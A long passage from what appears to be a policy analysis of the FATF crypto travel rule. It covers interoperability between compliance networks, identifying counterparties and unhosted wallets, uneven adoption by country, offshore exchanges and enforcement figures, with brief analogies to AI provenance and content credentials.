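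FATF responded with questions for exchanges to ask before choosing a tool, including whether it covers every asset the exchange offers, whether it always delivers the details before or with the transfer, and whether there are exchanges it cannot reach. An exchange should also be able to withhold details from a counterpart it does not trust, and to ask follow-up questions through a secure channel. IVMS101 gives little help with follow-up questions, and the industry told FATF that it still needed standards for messages about a record, such as those rejecting a transfer or querying a detail.

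### Why the networks stayed apart

Some obstacles are technical, because a network built around a central server works differently from one whose members contact each other directly. Sygna said that to link Sygna Bridge with TRISA in a trial, each side had to identify and verify the other's members, keep customers' data encrypted throughout the transfer, and follow a clear sequence of steps despite the two systems' different formats. Sygna called the last requirement perhaps the most complex.

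Connecting two networks is riskier for personal data than for less sensitive information, because a customer's details may go to a firm that the sender's own network has never examined. The record contains the customer's name and often a home address, and the sending exchange has to judge whether the recipient will keep them safe. Takei and Shudo report significant concerns in the European Union about sending personal data outside the region. Japan had to amend its law so that exchanges could send customers' details to each other without the customers' consent.

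This is also why most networks vet their members. If anyone could add an entry to a directory of exchanges, a criminal could register a company with a name similar to that of a real exchange and collect people's details. Vetting prevents this, but it divides the industry into groups that have each checked only their own members. To connect, two networks must each accept the other's checks or repeat them. Even within one network, FATF expects each exchange to assess its counterparts independently rather than rely only on the network's checks.

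Closed networks also have a commercial motive to stay incompatible, although neither FATF nor Takei and Shudo try to measure it. A closed network's main selling point is the list of exchanges a customer can reach through it. If a rival's members could reach the same exchanges, customers would have less reason to pay for membership. The alliances that Takei and Shudo surveyed were all trying to recruit more exchanges.

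Regulators can encourage networks to integrate, as South Korea's did. Two domestic networks, VerifyVASP and CODE, competed fiercely for members until the country's Financial Services Commission recommended in April 2022 that they integrate, according to Tiger Research's *How to Travel Your Crypto in Korea*. Competition then cooled. Korean firms still had a reason to use both networks after integration, and they added CODE as a precaution when VerifyVASP began to charge for its service.

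Japanese exchanges instead chose between foreign networks, some joining TRUST and others Sygna's. Tiger Research attributes the choice largely to where each exchange had its overseas branches and main business. As a result, Takei and Shudo found, a customer who wanted to move coins between exchanges in different groups had to send them through an unhosted wallet, which the customer controls without an exchange. The rule thus pushed honest customers towards the kind of transfer it covers least well. The coins still reached the second exchange, but in two transfers instead of one, and neither exchange had to send the other any information.

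### Penalties and workarounds

FATF did not accept delay, even though exchanges could reasonably complain that they had no way to reach the firms they were being asked to send messages to. Its standards require each exchange to get the details to its counterpart, but do not require tools to work together. One country told FATF that it would penalise exchanges that broke the rule, while recognising that incompatible tools made compliance harder. Another issued orders against an exchange because its tool covered too few assets or sent data late. Because the exchange is responsible for complying, it has a reason to demand better tools from its supplier.

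An exchange that cannot reach its counterpart can refuse the transfer, which is safe for the exchange but inconvenient for its customers. The Japanese exchange bitFlyer, for example, does not support sending to exchanges in Japan and other designated countries if those exchanges cannot share the required information through TRUST.

It is harder for the receiving exchange to refuse a transfer, because the coins arrive even if the details don't. It can quarantine the coins while it waits for the details. bitFlyer warns customers that it may contact them if the information is missing or unclear. If the details never come, the exchange can return the coins, but this may be awkward when the sending exchange sends from a wallet shared by many customers.

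Exchanges can avoid some of these problems by paying for several tools, much as a shop accepts cards from several payment networks. FATF notes that running more than one tool is a technical, operational and financial burden, which would fall hardest on small exchanges. A few countries reported that exchanges were building their own tools, though these would still have to reach exchanges that use different ones. One delegation doubted that the home-made tools would be effective.

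Takei and Shudo discuss another solution, modelled on correspondent banking. An exchange that belonged to several networks could act as a gateway between exchanges that have no network in common, passing on both the coins and the customer details. Takei and Shudo knew of no exchange that did this, and expected concerns about fees, privacy and complexity.

### How well the tools connect now

The links between networks have grown, but there is little public evidence about them, and much of it comes from vendors. Sygna (2022) announced in February 2022 that its network and TRISA could work together. In August 2023, TRISA announced that it had completed a trial with TRP. A successful trial shows that a connection is possible, but not how many exchanges use it or how many customers' details are sent over it.

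In FATF's 2024 update, companies reported that IVMS101 was in common use. They also reported some success in connecting tools and a larger volume of transactions using them, but differences in design and data protection requirements still caused problems. Workarounds short of full interoperability were not yet practical or added friction. FATF urged the industry to make the tools more compatible, if necessary by passing details through a chain of them.

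Later FATF publications have concentrated on supervision. In June 2025 FATF issued a collection of good practices for supervisors. In July 2026 it reported that 36 of the 91 countries with a travel rule law had taken some supervisory or enforcement action under it, up from 17 of 65 two years earlier (FATF, 2026). In the travel rule section of the 2026 update, FATF does not say whether the tools connect any better or what share of transfers arrive with their details. The networks are presumably still only partly connected.

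The gaps also cause exchanges to misjudge some transfers. Suppose exchange A looks up Bob's address in its network and no member claims it. Exchange A may conclude that Bob is using an unhosted wallet, when he has an account at a regulated exchange that uses a different tool. FATF warns about this kind of mistake, which can also interfere with detecting suspicious activity. An AI platform that could read only its own partners' provenance records might make a similar mistake and treat a properly documented image from elsewhere as having no known origin.

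## Crypto transfers: finding out who is at the other end

Before an exchange can send a customer's details, it has to know which firm, if any, controls the destination address. The address does not show this. The exchange can ask the customer, study the blockchain or query other exchanges, but none of these methods works for every address. If it gets the answer wrong, it may send the details to the wrong firm or fail to send them to the recipient's exchange. Even if it identifies the right firm, it has to decide whether to trust that firm with its customer's personal data.

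### Why an address does not name an institution

A bank assigns its customers' account numbers, and someone making an international payment normally gives a code for the recipient's bank as well. If Maria wires money from Lisbon to Daniel's bank account in Singapore, her bank uses the code to work out where to send the payment message.

Software can create a wallet address without an institution assigning it. Typically, it generates a secret key at random and computes the address from that key, without entering anyone's name in a register. Daniel's exchange can create an address for him the same way an app on his phone would, and the two addresses would look alike. Moving the coins later requires the right key, and the blockchain works the same way whether a company or a private person holds that key.

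In 2021, FATF said it knew of no proven way to identify the receiving exchange from the address alone "exhaustively, precisely, and accurately in all circumstances". Methods that work much of the time could still exist, but an exchange has to deal with whatever address its customer enters. In 2024, FATF reported that the public and private sectors still found this identification difficult. The travel rule section of FATF's July 2026 update mentions no new method.

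### Three decisions before any data moves

FATF describes three phases as guidance, not as a fixed procedure. If Maria sends crypto to Daniel, her exchange in Lisbon would need to answer three questions.

1. **Is there a firm at the other end?** Daniel's address might belong to an exchange or be an unhosted wallet.
2. **Which firm is it?** At this point the Lisbon exchange may have only a name. It looks the name up in a reliable database to establish which company it is dealing with.
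3. **Is the firm acceptable?** The Lisbon exchange decides whether to do business with the company and whether to send it customers' data.

Responsibility for finding out who is at the other end of a transfer is divided among supervisors, governments and the industry. Supervisors should require exchanges to vet their counterparts, and governments should maintain reliable lists that help exchanges identify them. Because of the technology, an exchange may not know whether there is a firm at the other end at all. FATF leaves that question largely to the industry, saying that travel rule tools should enable an exchange to locate its counterpart.

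### Ways to identify the firm

The table compares the main methods. The ratings are based on how each method works, not on measured error rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Privacy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the customer | Depends on the customer's knowledge and honesty | No outsider learns of the transfer | Any address |
| Blockchain analysis | Better for addresses with a history than for new ones | An outside analysis company may see which addresses its clients look up | Exchanges whose wallets analysts have identified |
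| Querying a shared directory | High if members must prove that they control an address | The operator or other members may see the address | Members only |
| An address that encodes the institution | High if it really came from the recipient's exchange | Only the two customers and their exchanges need to see it | Exchanges that issue such addresses |
| Public registers of licensed firms | Good for confirming a licence, but they do not link firms to addresses | No customer data involved | Countries that publish a register |

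The simplest method is for the exchange to ask Maria. 21 Analytics, which sells travel rule software, says in *FATF Recommendation 16 Updated* that she may have to enter Daniel's full name and the name of his exchange along with his address, depending on her exchange's software. If she doesn't know which exchange he uses, she can ask him. But some customers have a reason to lie. A sender who wants to keep his details from the recipient's exchange can claim that the destination is his own unhosted wallet.

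Blockchain analysis can link an address to an exchange without relying on the customer's word. Exchanges often collect coins from many customers' deposit addresses into a few large wallets. Once analysts know that one of these wallets belongs to a particular exchange, they can infer that the addresses that send coins to it do too. However, a new address has no transactions to analyse, so the method is least useful for the first payment to a new customer.

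A directory query asks member firms which of them controls an address. In the bulletin-board design described earlier, members see the address but no names. They can still look up the address's past transactions on a public blockchain, and the query suggests that another payment is coming. The directory also needs a way to stop members from claiming addresses they do not control in order to collect other exchanges' customer data.

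The Travel Address used by the Travel Rule Protocol removes the need to search, because it specifies where the sender's exchange should send the details. 21 Analytics' *Updated FATF Travel Rule Guidance* (2021) promotes it as helping with what the company considers the rule's biggest challenge, which is finding the responsible exchange and a way to communicate with it. But a fraudulent company could issue a valid Travel Address, so the Lisbon exchange would still have to check who had issued it.

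These methods work better together. The Lisbon exchange could ask Maria for the name of Daniel's exchange, check the blockchain for signs that she is right, and then ask that exchange to confirm that the address is its own. This is much more reliable than a guess, but it requires a working connection to the other exchange.

### Registers with missing entries

Once the Lisbon exchange has the other firm's name, a public register can help it find the right company. Several companies in different countries may trade under the same brand, and some may not have a licence. FATF says a national list should contain at least each firm's name and registered address, and it encourages countries to publish the list in a machine-readable format.

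Many countries have not done this. Research by one private firm found at least 34 jurisdictions that regulated crypto businesses without publishing which ones they had licensed or registered. Companies told FATF in 2024 that public lists made it easier to vet counterparts. Without usable lists, exchanges may have to gather the information by hand for each transaction.

A list also cannot include firms that the authorities have not yet licensed. In FATF's 2026 survey, 95 of 130 jurisdictions said they required crypto businesses to obtain a licence or register, but only 76 had licensed or registered one. Some jurisdictions were still struggling to identify the people and companies running such businesses.

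A legitimate firm may be missing from the crypto list too. A bank that offers crypto services might not appear because it may already have a banking licence and answer to a different regulator. FATF suggests that countries explain this to their industries, so that exchanges do not cut off such firms unnecessarily. A platform would create the same problem if it treated every company missing from a register of AI developers or resellers as illegitimate.

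### When an exchange looks like an unhosted wallet

When no member of its directory claims an address, an exchange may mistake an account on another network for an unhosted wallet. Suppose the Lisbon exchange makes this mistake with Daniel's address. It takes Daniel's name from Maria, files it, and sends the coins without a message because it believes there is no firm to receive one. The Singapore exchange then receives the coins without Maria's details and has to investigate or hold them. This can happen even if both exchanges follow their procedures correctly.

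The mistake also weakens sanctions checks. The Lisbon exchange can screen the name Maria gave it, but it doesn't know which company is receiving the coins or where that company operates. FATF says a sending exchange cannot fully manage the risk of breaching sanctions unless it identifies both the other exchange and the recipient's location before the transfer.

The mistake can also have legal consequences. The European Union (2023) calls unhosted wallets "self-hosted addresses" and defines them as addresses that are not linked to a crypto firm covered by its rules or to a similar firm outside the EU. An address at Daniel's exchange in Singapore is therefore not self-hosted, even if the Lisbon exchange's directory doesn't list that exchange. It would be safer for directories to return "unknown" for an unclaimed address and for exchanges to try another method before treating it as unhosted.

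Firms can also hide deliberately. In July 2026, FATF told exchanges to look for offshore crypto businesses that open accounts while posing as ordinary retail customers. An exchange may have checked the identity of such an account's holder without realising that the account serves many other people, whose names the exchange has never seen.

### Unhosted wallets and proof of ownership

If Daniel does keep his crypto in an app on his phone, the Lisbon exchange has no company at the other end to contact. It must still obtain both parties' details from Maria, check them against sanctions lists and watch for suspicious activity, but FATF does not expect it to send the details to Daniel. If Daniel sent crypto from his wallet to Maria's account, the exchange would again ask Maria for the details. If she did not answer, it might consider reporting the transaction as suspicious.

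The information about Daniel is much less reliable than in a transfer between exchanges, because no exchange has checked his identity and Maria may be the only source. The nearest AI equivalent is an open-weight model running on someone's own computer. A hosting site could ask who was downloading the model, but no company at the other end could confirm the answer.

FATF notes that unhosted wallets may attract criminals because they offer anonymity and make it easy to move funds quickly. It lets exchanges limit or refuse transfers involving these wallets, or deal only with those they have assessed as reliable. In its 2026 update, FATF describes scam operations that launder money through chains of transactions across several unhosted wallets. It tells exchanges to apply stricter checks to higher-risk wallets but does not call for a general ban.

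In the European Union, an exchange must also verify whether a customer owns or controls an unhosted wallet when the customer sends more than €1,000 to it or receives more than €1,000 from it. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes guidelines for financial firms, lists several acceptable methods, according to *A deep dive into self-hosted wallet transaction requirements under the EU TFR* by Notabene, which sells travel rule software.

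Suppose Maria wants to move €5,000 from her exchange to a wallet on her own phone. The exchange could ask her to do one of the following:

- **Sign a message.** The exchange gives her a specific piece of text, and her wallet signs it with its secret key. The exchange checks that the signature matches the address.
- **Send a set amount.** She transfers a sum chosen in advance from the wallet to the exchange.
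- **Show the wallet.** She displays the address, either during a live call or through an automated process.

The exchange could also use analytical software. The EBA requires at least one method, and a combination if a single method is not reliable enough. According to Notabene's *Key takeaways from the EBA's consultation on Travel Rule Guidelines*, the EBA's draft had required at least two methods in every case.

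Signing a message is a fairly strong test because it requires the secret key. It can catch a customer who passes off an account at another exchange as a private wallet, since the other exchange normally keeps the key, so the customer cannot sign. But a signature proves only that someone with the key cooperated. If Maria falsely said that Daniel's wallet was hers, Daniel could sign the message for her.

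The check also helps less when Maria truthfully says the wallet is Daniel's. It can confirm that the wallet is not hers, but it does not establish who Daniel is. Under the European Union regulation, exchanges should not, in principle, have to verify the details of an unhosted wallet's user. If the exchange learns that those details are wrong, or notices unusual patterns, it should take additional measures where appropriate.

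EU lawmakers were unsure whether this was enough. The regulation required the European Commission to assess by 1 July 2026 whether the ownership checks were effective and proportionate, and whether unhosted wallets needed further measures, including possible restrictions.

### Sending personal data to a stranger

The next step after finding the right exchange is to give it Maria's details, which creates a privacy problem. Banks that send each other payments usually have an established relationship, directly or through correspondent banks, but two crypto exchanges can handle the same transfer without ever having dealt with each other.

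The details are also more revealing than those in a bank payment. Under the European Union rules, they can include Maria's postal address, identity document number, customer number and wallet address. On a public blockchain, anyone who connects her name to a wallet address can look up the other payments made with it. If the Singapore exchange leaked its records, a thief might learn where she lived and roughly how much crypto she had.

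FATF says the sending exchange must vet its counterpart before it sends any customer data. FATF's 2021 guidance suggests that the Lisbon exchange ask the Singapore exchange for information about itself and check the answers against company registers, ownership records and lists of licensed firms. The Lisbon exchange can also look for court rulings, regulatory penalties and press reports, and consult published assessments of how well Singapore supervises the industry. FATF suggests starting with the standard questionnaire that banks already use for their correspondents.

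The Lisbon exchange should also review the other firm's anti-money-laundering controls and confirm that they are independently audited. It must separately judge whether the firm can keep personal data safe, because a firm that is good at detecting criminals might still have poor computer security.

Exchanges do not have to repeat all this for every transfer. FATF expects them to update their assessments periodically, and sooner if new information emerges, such as news of a penalty. This makes regular traffic between large exchanges manageable. The first transfer to an unfamiliar exchange is harder, because the customer may expect the payment to take minutes and a proper review will probably take longer.

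The European Union has stricter requirements for dealings with foreign firms. It treats an ongoing relationship with a crypto firm outside the EU as a form of correspondent banking, so the EU exchange must look into the firm's reputation, supervision and controls. The exchange must also assess whether the firm can receive and store the data as EU privacy law requires.

Sometimes the exchange cannot lawfully send the data. Under the regulation, the EBA is to issue guidelines on how to decide whether to execute, reject or suspend the transfer in such cases. FATF's exception for counterparts with poor security, described earlier, protects the customer's data but leaves the receiving exchange without the information the travel rule was meant to provide.

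Due diligence is a reasonable but partial answer to the privacy objection. It can keep Maria's details away from a careless or criminal firm, but even a well-run firm can suffer a breach. The risk also lasts for years, because the European Union generally requires firms to keep these records for five years before deleting the personal data, and member states may extend that period by up to another five.

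Crypto exchanges must send the full details even after vetting. Banks may send a reference number instead for domestic wires, but FATF tells countries to treat every crypto transfer as international. The receiving exchange also needs the sender's name at once for its sanctions check.

Some AI schemes would not have this constraint. If a model's developer needed a customer's identity only to investigate misuse afterwards, the reseller could keep the name and pass on a reference number with each request. The developer would hold much less personal data, but it would depend on the reseller to keep accurate records and answer when asked.

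## Crypto transfers: countries that do not apply the rule

Even if an exchange identifies the right counterpart and can reach it, the travel rule may bind only one of them, because countries have adopted it at different times. FATF calls this the sunrise issue because the rule, like the sunrise, reaches some countries before others. Firms bound by the rule cannot fully comply until it is in force everywhere. By 2026, most of the countries that FATF surveyed about the rule had passed a law. Most of the countries with a law had taken no supervisory or enforcement action under it, and several ways of moving crypto avoided the rule entirely.

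Suppose Daniel moves his account from Singapore to an exchange in Argentina, which reported in 2026 that it had no travel rule law. If Maria sends him crypto, her exchange in Lisbon must send both customers' details, but no travel rule requires the Argentine exchange to have a system for receiving them. A transfer from Daniel to Maria is harder to handle, because his exchange has no travel rule duty to send any details and the coins reach Lisbon anyway. The Lisbon exchange then has to get the details from Maria, hold the coins or send them back.

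### How many countries have a law

FATF surveys its global network every year. The table shows how many jurisdictions reported a travel rule law for crypto.

| Year | Jurisdictions with a law | Jurisdictions counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 | 90 | 39% |
| 2024 | 65 | 94 | 69% |
| 2025 | 85 | 117 | 73% |
| 2026 | 91 | 109 | 83% |

The third column leaves out many jurisdictions. Of the 205 in FATF's network, 58 did not answer the 2026 survey, and FATF assumes they have made no progress. FATF also excludes countries that ban crypto businesses outright, and it does not ask about the travel rule in countries that have yet to decide whether to regulate the sector. The 91 jurisdictions with a travel rule law make up 44% of all 205.

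The smaller denominator also exaggerates the latest rise. Six more jurisdictions had a law in 2026 than in 2025, but FATF counted eight fewer jurisdictions in total. With the 2025 denominator, the share would have risen from 73% to 78%. In its methods note, FATF reports 129 respondents to the travel rule questions without explaining how that number relates to the 109.

Countries report these figures themselves, and FATF does not verify them. FATF's formal assessments are less encouraging, with only 43 of 149 jurisdictions found to meet or mostly meet the criterion that includes the travel rule as of April 2026. That criterion also covers other preventive measures, and some of the assessments date from 2020, so some countries may have passed laws since. But the gap between the reported figures and the assessments is large enough to suggest that counting the countries with a law overstates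 adoption.

Vendors sometimes use a more generous count of jurisdictions that have adopted the rule. Notabene's *93% of jurisdictions have Travel Rule in Force or in Progress* includes 11 jurisdictions that were still working on a law, along with those where the rule was in force. Notabene says the remaining gap is enforcement.

### Laws that supervisors have yet to enforce

The enforcement figures support Notabene. By 2026, 55 of the 91 jurisdictions with a travel rule law had taken no supervisory action focused on the rule, such as issuing a finding, directive or penalty. FATF describes this as "almost half" in its executive summary, but it is 60%.

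FATF also says that the 2026 results show progress on the previous year, but the number of jurisdictions that had taken action rose by only one, from 35 of 85 (FATF, 2025) to 36. Most of the improvement came between 2024 and 2025, when the number rose from 17 to 35.

There are innocent explanations. Many of the laws are new, and supervisors may still be hiring staff, talking to firms or working on cases. A supervisor may also get a firm to fix its problems without taking formal action. FATF gives all these reasons except hiring, and adds that supervisors may find the rule difficult to supervise.

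The delay still puts exchanges that comply at a disadvantage, because they have to pay for tools and sometimes hold up their customers' transfers, while rivals that ignore the rule do neither. In 2024, companies told FATF that weak enforcement, even in countries with a law, gave them too little reason to do more. Where supervisors did act, some of the firms had collected poor data or missed the deadline for exchanging it with particular foreign firms.

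### Why both ends matter

Because the rule works only when the exchanges on both sides of a transfer apply it, it covers fewer transfers than you might expect from the share of countries that have it. If a share *s* of exchanges are in countries with the rule, and transfers pair exchanges at random, then each side of a transfer has a chance *s* of being covered, and the chance that both are covered is *s*².

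With the 2023 figure of 39%, the rule would apply at both ends of about 15% of transfers, at only one end of 48%, and at neither end of 37%. With the 2026 figure of 83%, it would apply at both ends of about 69% of transfers and at only one end of 28%. If only the 36 jurisdictions that have taken action counted as covered, *s* would be 33%, and about 11% of transfers would have enforcement at both ends.

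These numbers are only illustrative, because FATF's survey gives every country the same weight, while real transfers are concentrated in a few large markets. FATF also publishes a table of its members and other jurisdictions with significant crypto activity, which together make up about 97% of the global market (FATF, 2026). Of the 69 jurisdictions listed, 55 reported a travel rule law. Argentina, Cambodia, Colombia and Vietnam had none, while Kenya, Panama, Russia and Thailand were working on one. The other six ban crypto businesses. If the largest markets are among the 55, coverage by value could be well above 69%.

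The share of transfers the rule covers also depends on which exchanges transfer to each other. Customers of a regulated exchange may mostly deal with other regulated exchanges, which would raise coverage. But someone laundering money will look for an exchange that does not ask for names, so coverage of the transfers that matter most could be much lower than coverage of ordinary ones.

The same arithmetic applies to any AI scheme that needs one party to attach a record and another to read it. If half of image generators attached signed records and half of social networks displayed them, viewers would see the record on about a quarter of generated images, assuming a generator's use of records was unrelated to a network's display of them and nothing removed the record in between.

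### Dealing with a firm that has no duty to comply

Until every country applies the travel rule, each country that does has to decide which foreign firms its exchanges may deal with. In FATF's 2023 survey, 62 jurisdictions had a travel rule law or were working on one. Of these, 13 let exchanges deal only with foreign firms that were licensed and complied with the rule, while 17 let them deal with any firm.

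The 2024 survey covered the 65 jurisdictions that had already passed a law, so the two years are not directly comparable. The table gives their answers and the likely result for an exchange that wants to send crypto to a licensed firm in a country without the rule.

| Foreign firms allowed | Jurisdictions | Can the transfer go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed or registered firms | 5 | Yes |
| Licensed or registered firms that comply with the travel rule | 15 | Only if the foreign firm complies voluntarily |
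| Firms licensed in particular countries, complying with the rule, or both | 4 | Depends on the country and the firm |
| Unlicensed firms too, if the exchange takes steps to reduce the risk | 12 | Yes |
| Any firm | 10 | Yes |

FATF does not say what the other 19 jurisdictions do.

A strict policy gives foreign firms a reason to comply, but it cuts off customers who have done nothing wrong and may lead them to move coins through a private wallet. A permissive policy lets transfers continue but puts no pressure on foreign firms to comply. It also makes vetting harder, because the exchange has to work out whether each foreign firm has a licence, whether any travel rule applies to it and how risky it is. FATF expects exchanges to comply with sanctions even when only one end of a transfer has a travel rule duty.

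Of the 80 jurisdictions that had a law or were working on one in 2024, 26 were phasing it in or allowing their firms a grace period. Some applied the rule only in certain circumstances or above a higher threshold. Others let firms process the data by hand with a short delay. Grace periods are reasonable when the tools are immature, but a country can then appear in the adoption figures before its firms have to comply in full.

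### Pressure on firms and countries

FATF notes that a sending exchange can require its counterpart to comply with the travel rule regardless of the law in the counterpart's country. The Lisbon exchange could make this a contractual condition of doing business with the Argentine one. It could also warn that it will return any coins that arrive without the details the rule requires. The threat is credible if the Argentine exchange's customers often send money to Europe. A small exchange has much less leverage over a large foreign one.

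Governments can go further by controlling access to their markets. FATF requires countries to license crypto firms created there and allows them to license foreign firms that serve their residents. In the 2026 survey, 39 jurisdictions reported doing both. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026) describes an example from Japan, where the regulator warned Binance, the world's largest exchange, to stop serving Japanese residents without registering. Binance bought a registered Japanese exchange, moved its Japanese customers there and made them verify their identities again. By 30 November 2023, it had stopped offering them trading on its global platform.

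Regulators can restrict advertising by less cooperative firms and ask app stores to remove their apps. Japan asked Apple and Google to remove the apps of several unregistered exchanges in early 2025. Since October 2023, crypto firms that promote services to consumers in the United Kingdom, even from abroad, have had to register or get their advertising approved. The British regulator surveyed 150 firms before the change, and only 24 replied. It has since issued more than 2,300 alerts about illegal promotions and asked Apple and Google more than 60 times to remove apps.

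The United States has used criminal law against crypto exchanges. In February 2025, OKX, a large exchange based in the Seychelles, pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and agreed to pay more than $504 million. OKX officially barred American customers, but staff told some of them how to get around the ban by entering false information. Until November 2022, customers could open accounts and trade without an identity check. Binance had pleaded guilty in 2023 and paid more than $4.3 billion for offences that included failing to register and breaching sanctions law.

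As in the Lloyds case, prosecutors relied on laws other than the travel rule. The prosecutions still help the rule, because an exchange that does not know its customers has no reliable names to send. The size of the penalties depended on how much the firms valued American customers, and few other countries could impose similar penalties.

FATF puts pressure on governments through its assessments. As of April 2026, it rated one jurisdiction, the Bahamas, fully compliant with its crypto standard, 51 largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 not compliant. The new round of country evaluations that began in 2025 also covers crypto rules, according to TRM Labs' *FATF Updates on Recommendation 15 Implementation*. The public table of large crypto markets shows which governments have yet to pass a law. Australia moved from "in progress" in 2025 to "yes" in 2026, although the table cannot show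 whether publicity contributed to the change.

Firms can also lose business because of their country's poor record. FATF says governments may treat all crypto firms from a country without effective licensing as higher-risk, which means more questions and delays for those firms abroad. FATF's best-known sanction is its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. It bases the list on a country's whole anti-money-laundering system, so a missing travel rule alone is unlikely to put a country on it.

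### Offshore exchanges

An offshore exchange serves customers outside the country where it is set up. Many do this legally, but some choose a country with weak rules and then seek customers elsewhere without a licence. FATF reports that some of these unlicensed firms ask for little or no identification and use their lower compliance costs to offer better prices than regulated rivals.

Investigators can find it difficult to establish who is responsible for a customer. When French investigators asked an exchange based in France for information, it replied that another branch of its global group served those customers. In several cases, the branch was in a country with little or no crypto regulation. Spanish investigators had a similar experience, except that the supposed branch turned out to be an outside company that only processed data. That company had no crypto licence and disputed the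 investigators' right to request information.

Other offshore firms pose as retail customers of a regulated exchange. In one Estonian case, an unlicensed firm did this at a licensed exchange. The exchange treated several such clients as private individuals, although they traded very frequently and at regular intervals, and their email addresses contained the name of an automated trading platform. The exchange later lost its licence.

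This defeats the travel rule even when every message is complete. If one of the hidden firm's customers sent money through such an account, the Estonian exchange would pass on the account holder's name instead of the customer's, and the next exchange would see nothing missing. A reseller of AI services could cause the same problem by opening a personal account with a model's developer and letting many people use it. The developer would have a verified name for every request, but it would rarely be the name of the person who made the request.

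### Decentralised finance and person-to-person transfers

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, uses programs on a blockchain to let people trade, lend and borrow without handing their coins to a company. FATF applies its standards if someone controls the service, even if the authorities cannot easily identify that person. The standards do not cover a truly decentralised service, because there is nobody to carry out the duties.

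In 2025, FATF said most DeFi services were decentralised in name only. If that is right, the standards should cover most of them, but in practice they cover very few. In the 2026 survey, 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any DeFi service on their territory that met the definition of a crypto firm. Four had imposed licensing requirements, two had licensed or registered a service, and one had taken enforcement action.

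The 2025 figures looked better, probably because the two surveys measured different things. In 2025, 47 jurisdictions said they required certain DeFi services to obtain a licence, and seven said they had taken action. So many countries are unlikely to have reversed their policies in a year. The 2025 figures came only from jurisdictions that had a travel rule law or were working on one, and respondents had different answers to choose from.

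People can also send crypto directly from one unhosted wallet to another, with no firm involved to apply the rule. Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of these transfers, 58 called it high. FATF tried to measure the volume of these transfers but could not give definitive figures because different companies' data disagreed too much. Only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collect and assess such data themselves.

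Stablecoins are crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Many of the companies that issue them can freeze their tokens in any wallet, including an unhosted one, which offers a partial substitute for the travel rule. One issuer froze more than $29 million held by a Cambodian financial group that the authorities had linked to scams. The group then launched its own dollar-linked stablecoin and advertised it as immune to freezing. The episode suggests that freezing works well enough for criminals to want to avoid it, and that they can respond quickly.

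### Countries that ban crypto

A country can meet FATF's standards by banning crypto businesses instead of regulating them. The number of countries with a full or partial ban rose from 16 in 2023 to 33 in 2026. Of those 33, 21 had full bans and 12 had partial ones. Partial bans often forbid people to pay for goods with crypto but let them hold it as an investment.

Bans are hard to enforce. One government told FATF that making its ban work took considerable resources and expertise, contrary to the belief that a ban is cheaper than licensing. FATF rates only six of the 33 jurisdictions largely compliant. But enforcement has increased. In 2026, 16 of the 21 jurisdictions with full bans said they had acted against illegal crypto firms, compared with 9 of 17 a year earlier. FATF still reports no progress on enforcement in its list of key findings, which is inconsistent with its own figures.

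The main risk is that restrictions suppress regulated business and push users towards offshore platforms. This happened in Nigeria, which effectively barred banks from dealing with crypto firms between 2021 and 2023. Nigeria has since switched to licensing, under a law introduced in 2025.

A crypto ban can leave the travel rule with nothing to apply to, because the country has no licensed firm that could send or check customers' details. Residents who keep using crypto go to foreign exchanges. The adoption figures also exclude countries with a full ban, which raises the reported percentage of countries that have adopted the rule.

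### Does the rule reduce crime?

FATF's surveys count laws, licences, inspections and penalties, so they do not measure the rule's effect on crime. Estimating that effect would also require data on how many transfers arrive with accurate details, how often those details stop a payment or help an investigation, and how much criminal money moves to other channels instead.

The rule probably has some effect. The details sent with a transfer make sanctions checks possible, and if a crime comes to light later, investigators can ask two firms for records instead of starting with an anonymous address. Even criminals who avoid regulated exchanges may have to accept worse prices, slower service or a greater risk of being cheated.

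The doubts are mostly about how easily criminals can avoid the rule. In 2025, North Korea stole $1.46 billion in crypto from the exchange ByBit, the largest theft of its kind. The thieves moved the money through about 125,000 Ethereum wallets and used unregistered brokers, among other methods. By June, the authorities and industry had recovered only 3.8% of it, according to FATF. The Cambodian group laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, while dozens of countries were adopting the travel rule.

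FATF blames this kind of abuse partly on uneven adoption, and argues that the rule will work properly only when every country applies and enforces it. That argument is plausible for offshore exchanges, which need a country that will tolerate them, but less convincing for transfers between unhosted wallets, which the rule would not cover even if all 205 jurisdictions enforced it. How much crime universal adoption could prevent therefore depends on how much criminals still need a regulated exchange, for example to turn crypto into ordinary money.

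The closest thing to a comparison in FATF's reports comes from TRM Labs, which sells blockchain analysis. TRM saw preliminary signs that offshore exchanges may have significantly more exposure to illicit activity than regulated local ones. Regulation could produce this difference by deterring criminals, or by merely moving them to other exchanges, which might leave the total amount of crime unchanged. Regulated exchanges also differ from offshore ones in many ways besides the travel rule, such as how carefully they check new customers. A better test would follow criminal funds before and after a country began to enforce the rule, including money that left for DeFi services, private wallets and foreign exchanges.

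The rule's drawbacks are easier to identify, although FATF's updates do not add them up. They include the expense of the tools, privacy risks and refused transfers. Regulated firms may also lose business to offshore rivals that skip the checks, and supervisors would then see less of the market.

FATF finds that countries with fewer resources struggle most to implement its crypto standards. When exchanges elsewhere refuse to deal with firms in those countries, honest customers there lose access to transfers because their government has not passed the required law or cannot supervise compliance. An AI provenance rule could similarly exclude developers in poorer countries if large platforms accepted only models and images signed by authorities whose services those developers could not afford.

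## Generated content: what happens to credentials and watermarks on platforms

Several large AI companies now attach a signed record of origin to the images they generate, and some also add an invisible watermark. Neither reliably reaches the people who see the images. In a March 2026 test, the best social platforms labelled two thirds of AI-generated posts and the worst labelled about one in seven. Some platforms did not read the format a generator used, and many discard the record when they process an upload. Banks had similar trouble with wire transfers, but a bank that receives a payment without a name has to decide what to do about it, while people who see an unlabelled image have no such obligation.

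### One image from generator to repost

Suppose Elena asks an AI image generator for a picture of a flooded street in Porto. She crops it in an editing program and posts it on a social network. A friend sends a copy to Tom through a messaging app, and Tom reposts it on a second network with a caption that presents it as news.

The steps below show how the record would develop if every company involved followed the C2PA standard. They come from an explainer by C2PA, the coalition that writes the standard, and from its paper answering common criticisms (C2PA, 2025).

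1. The generator writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. Two are compulsory: a list of actions, such as "created", and a hash of the picture. A field in the list of actions identifies the source as an AI system.
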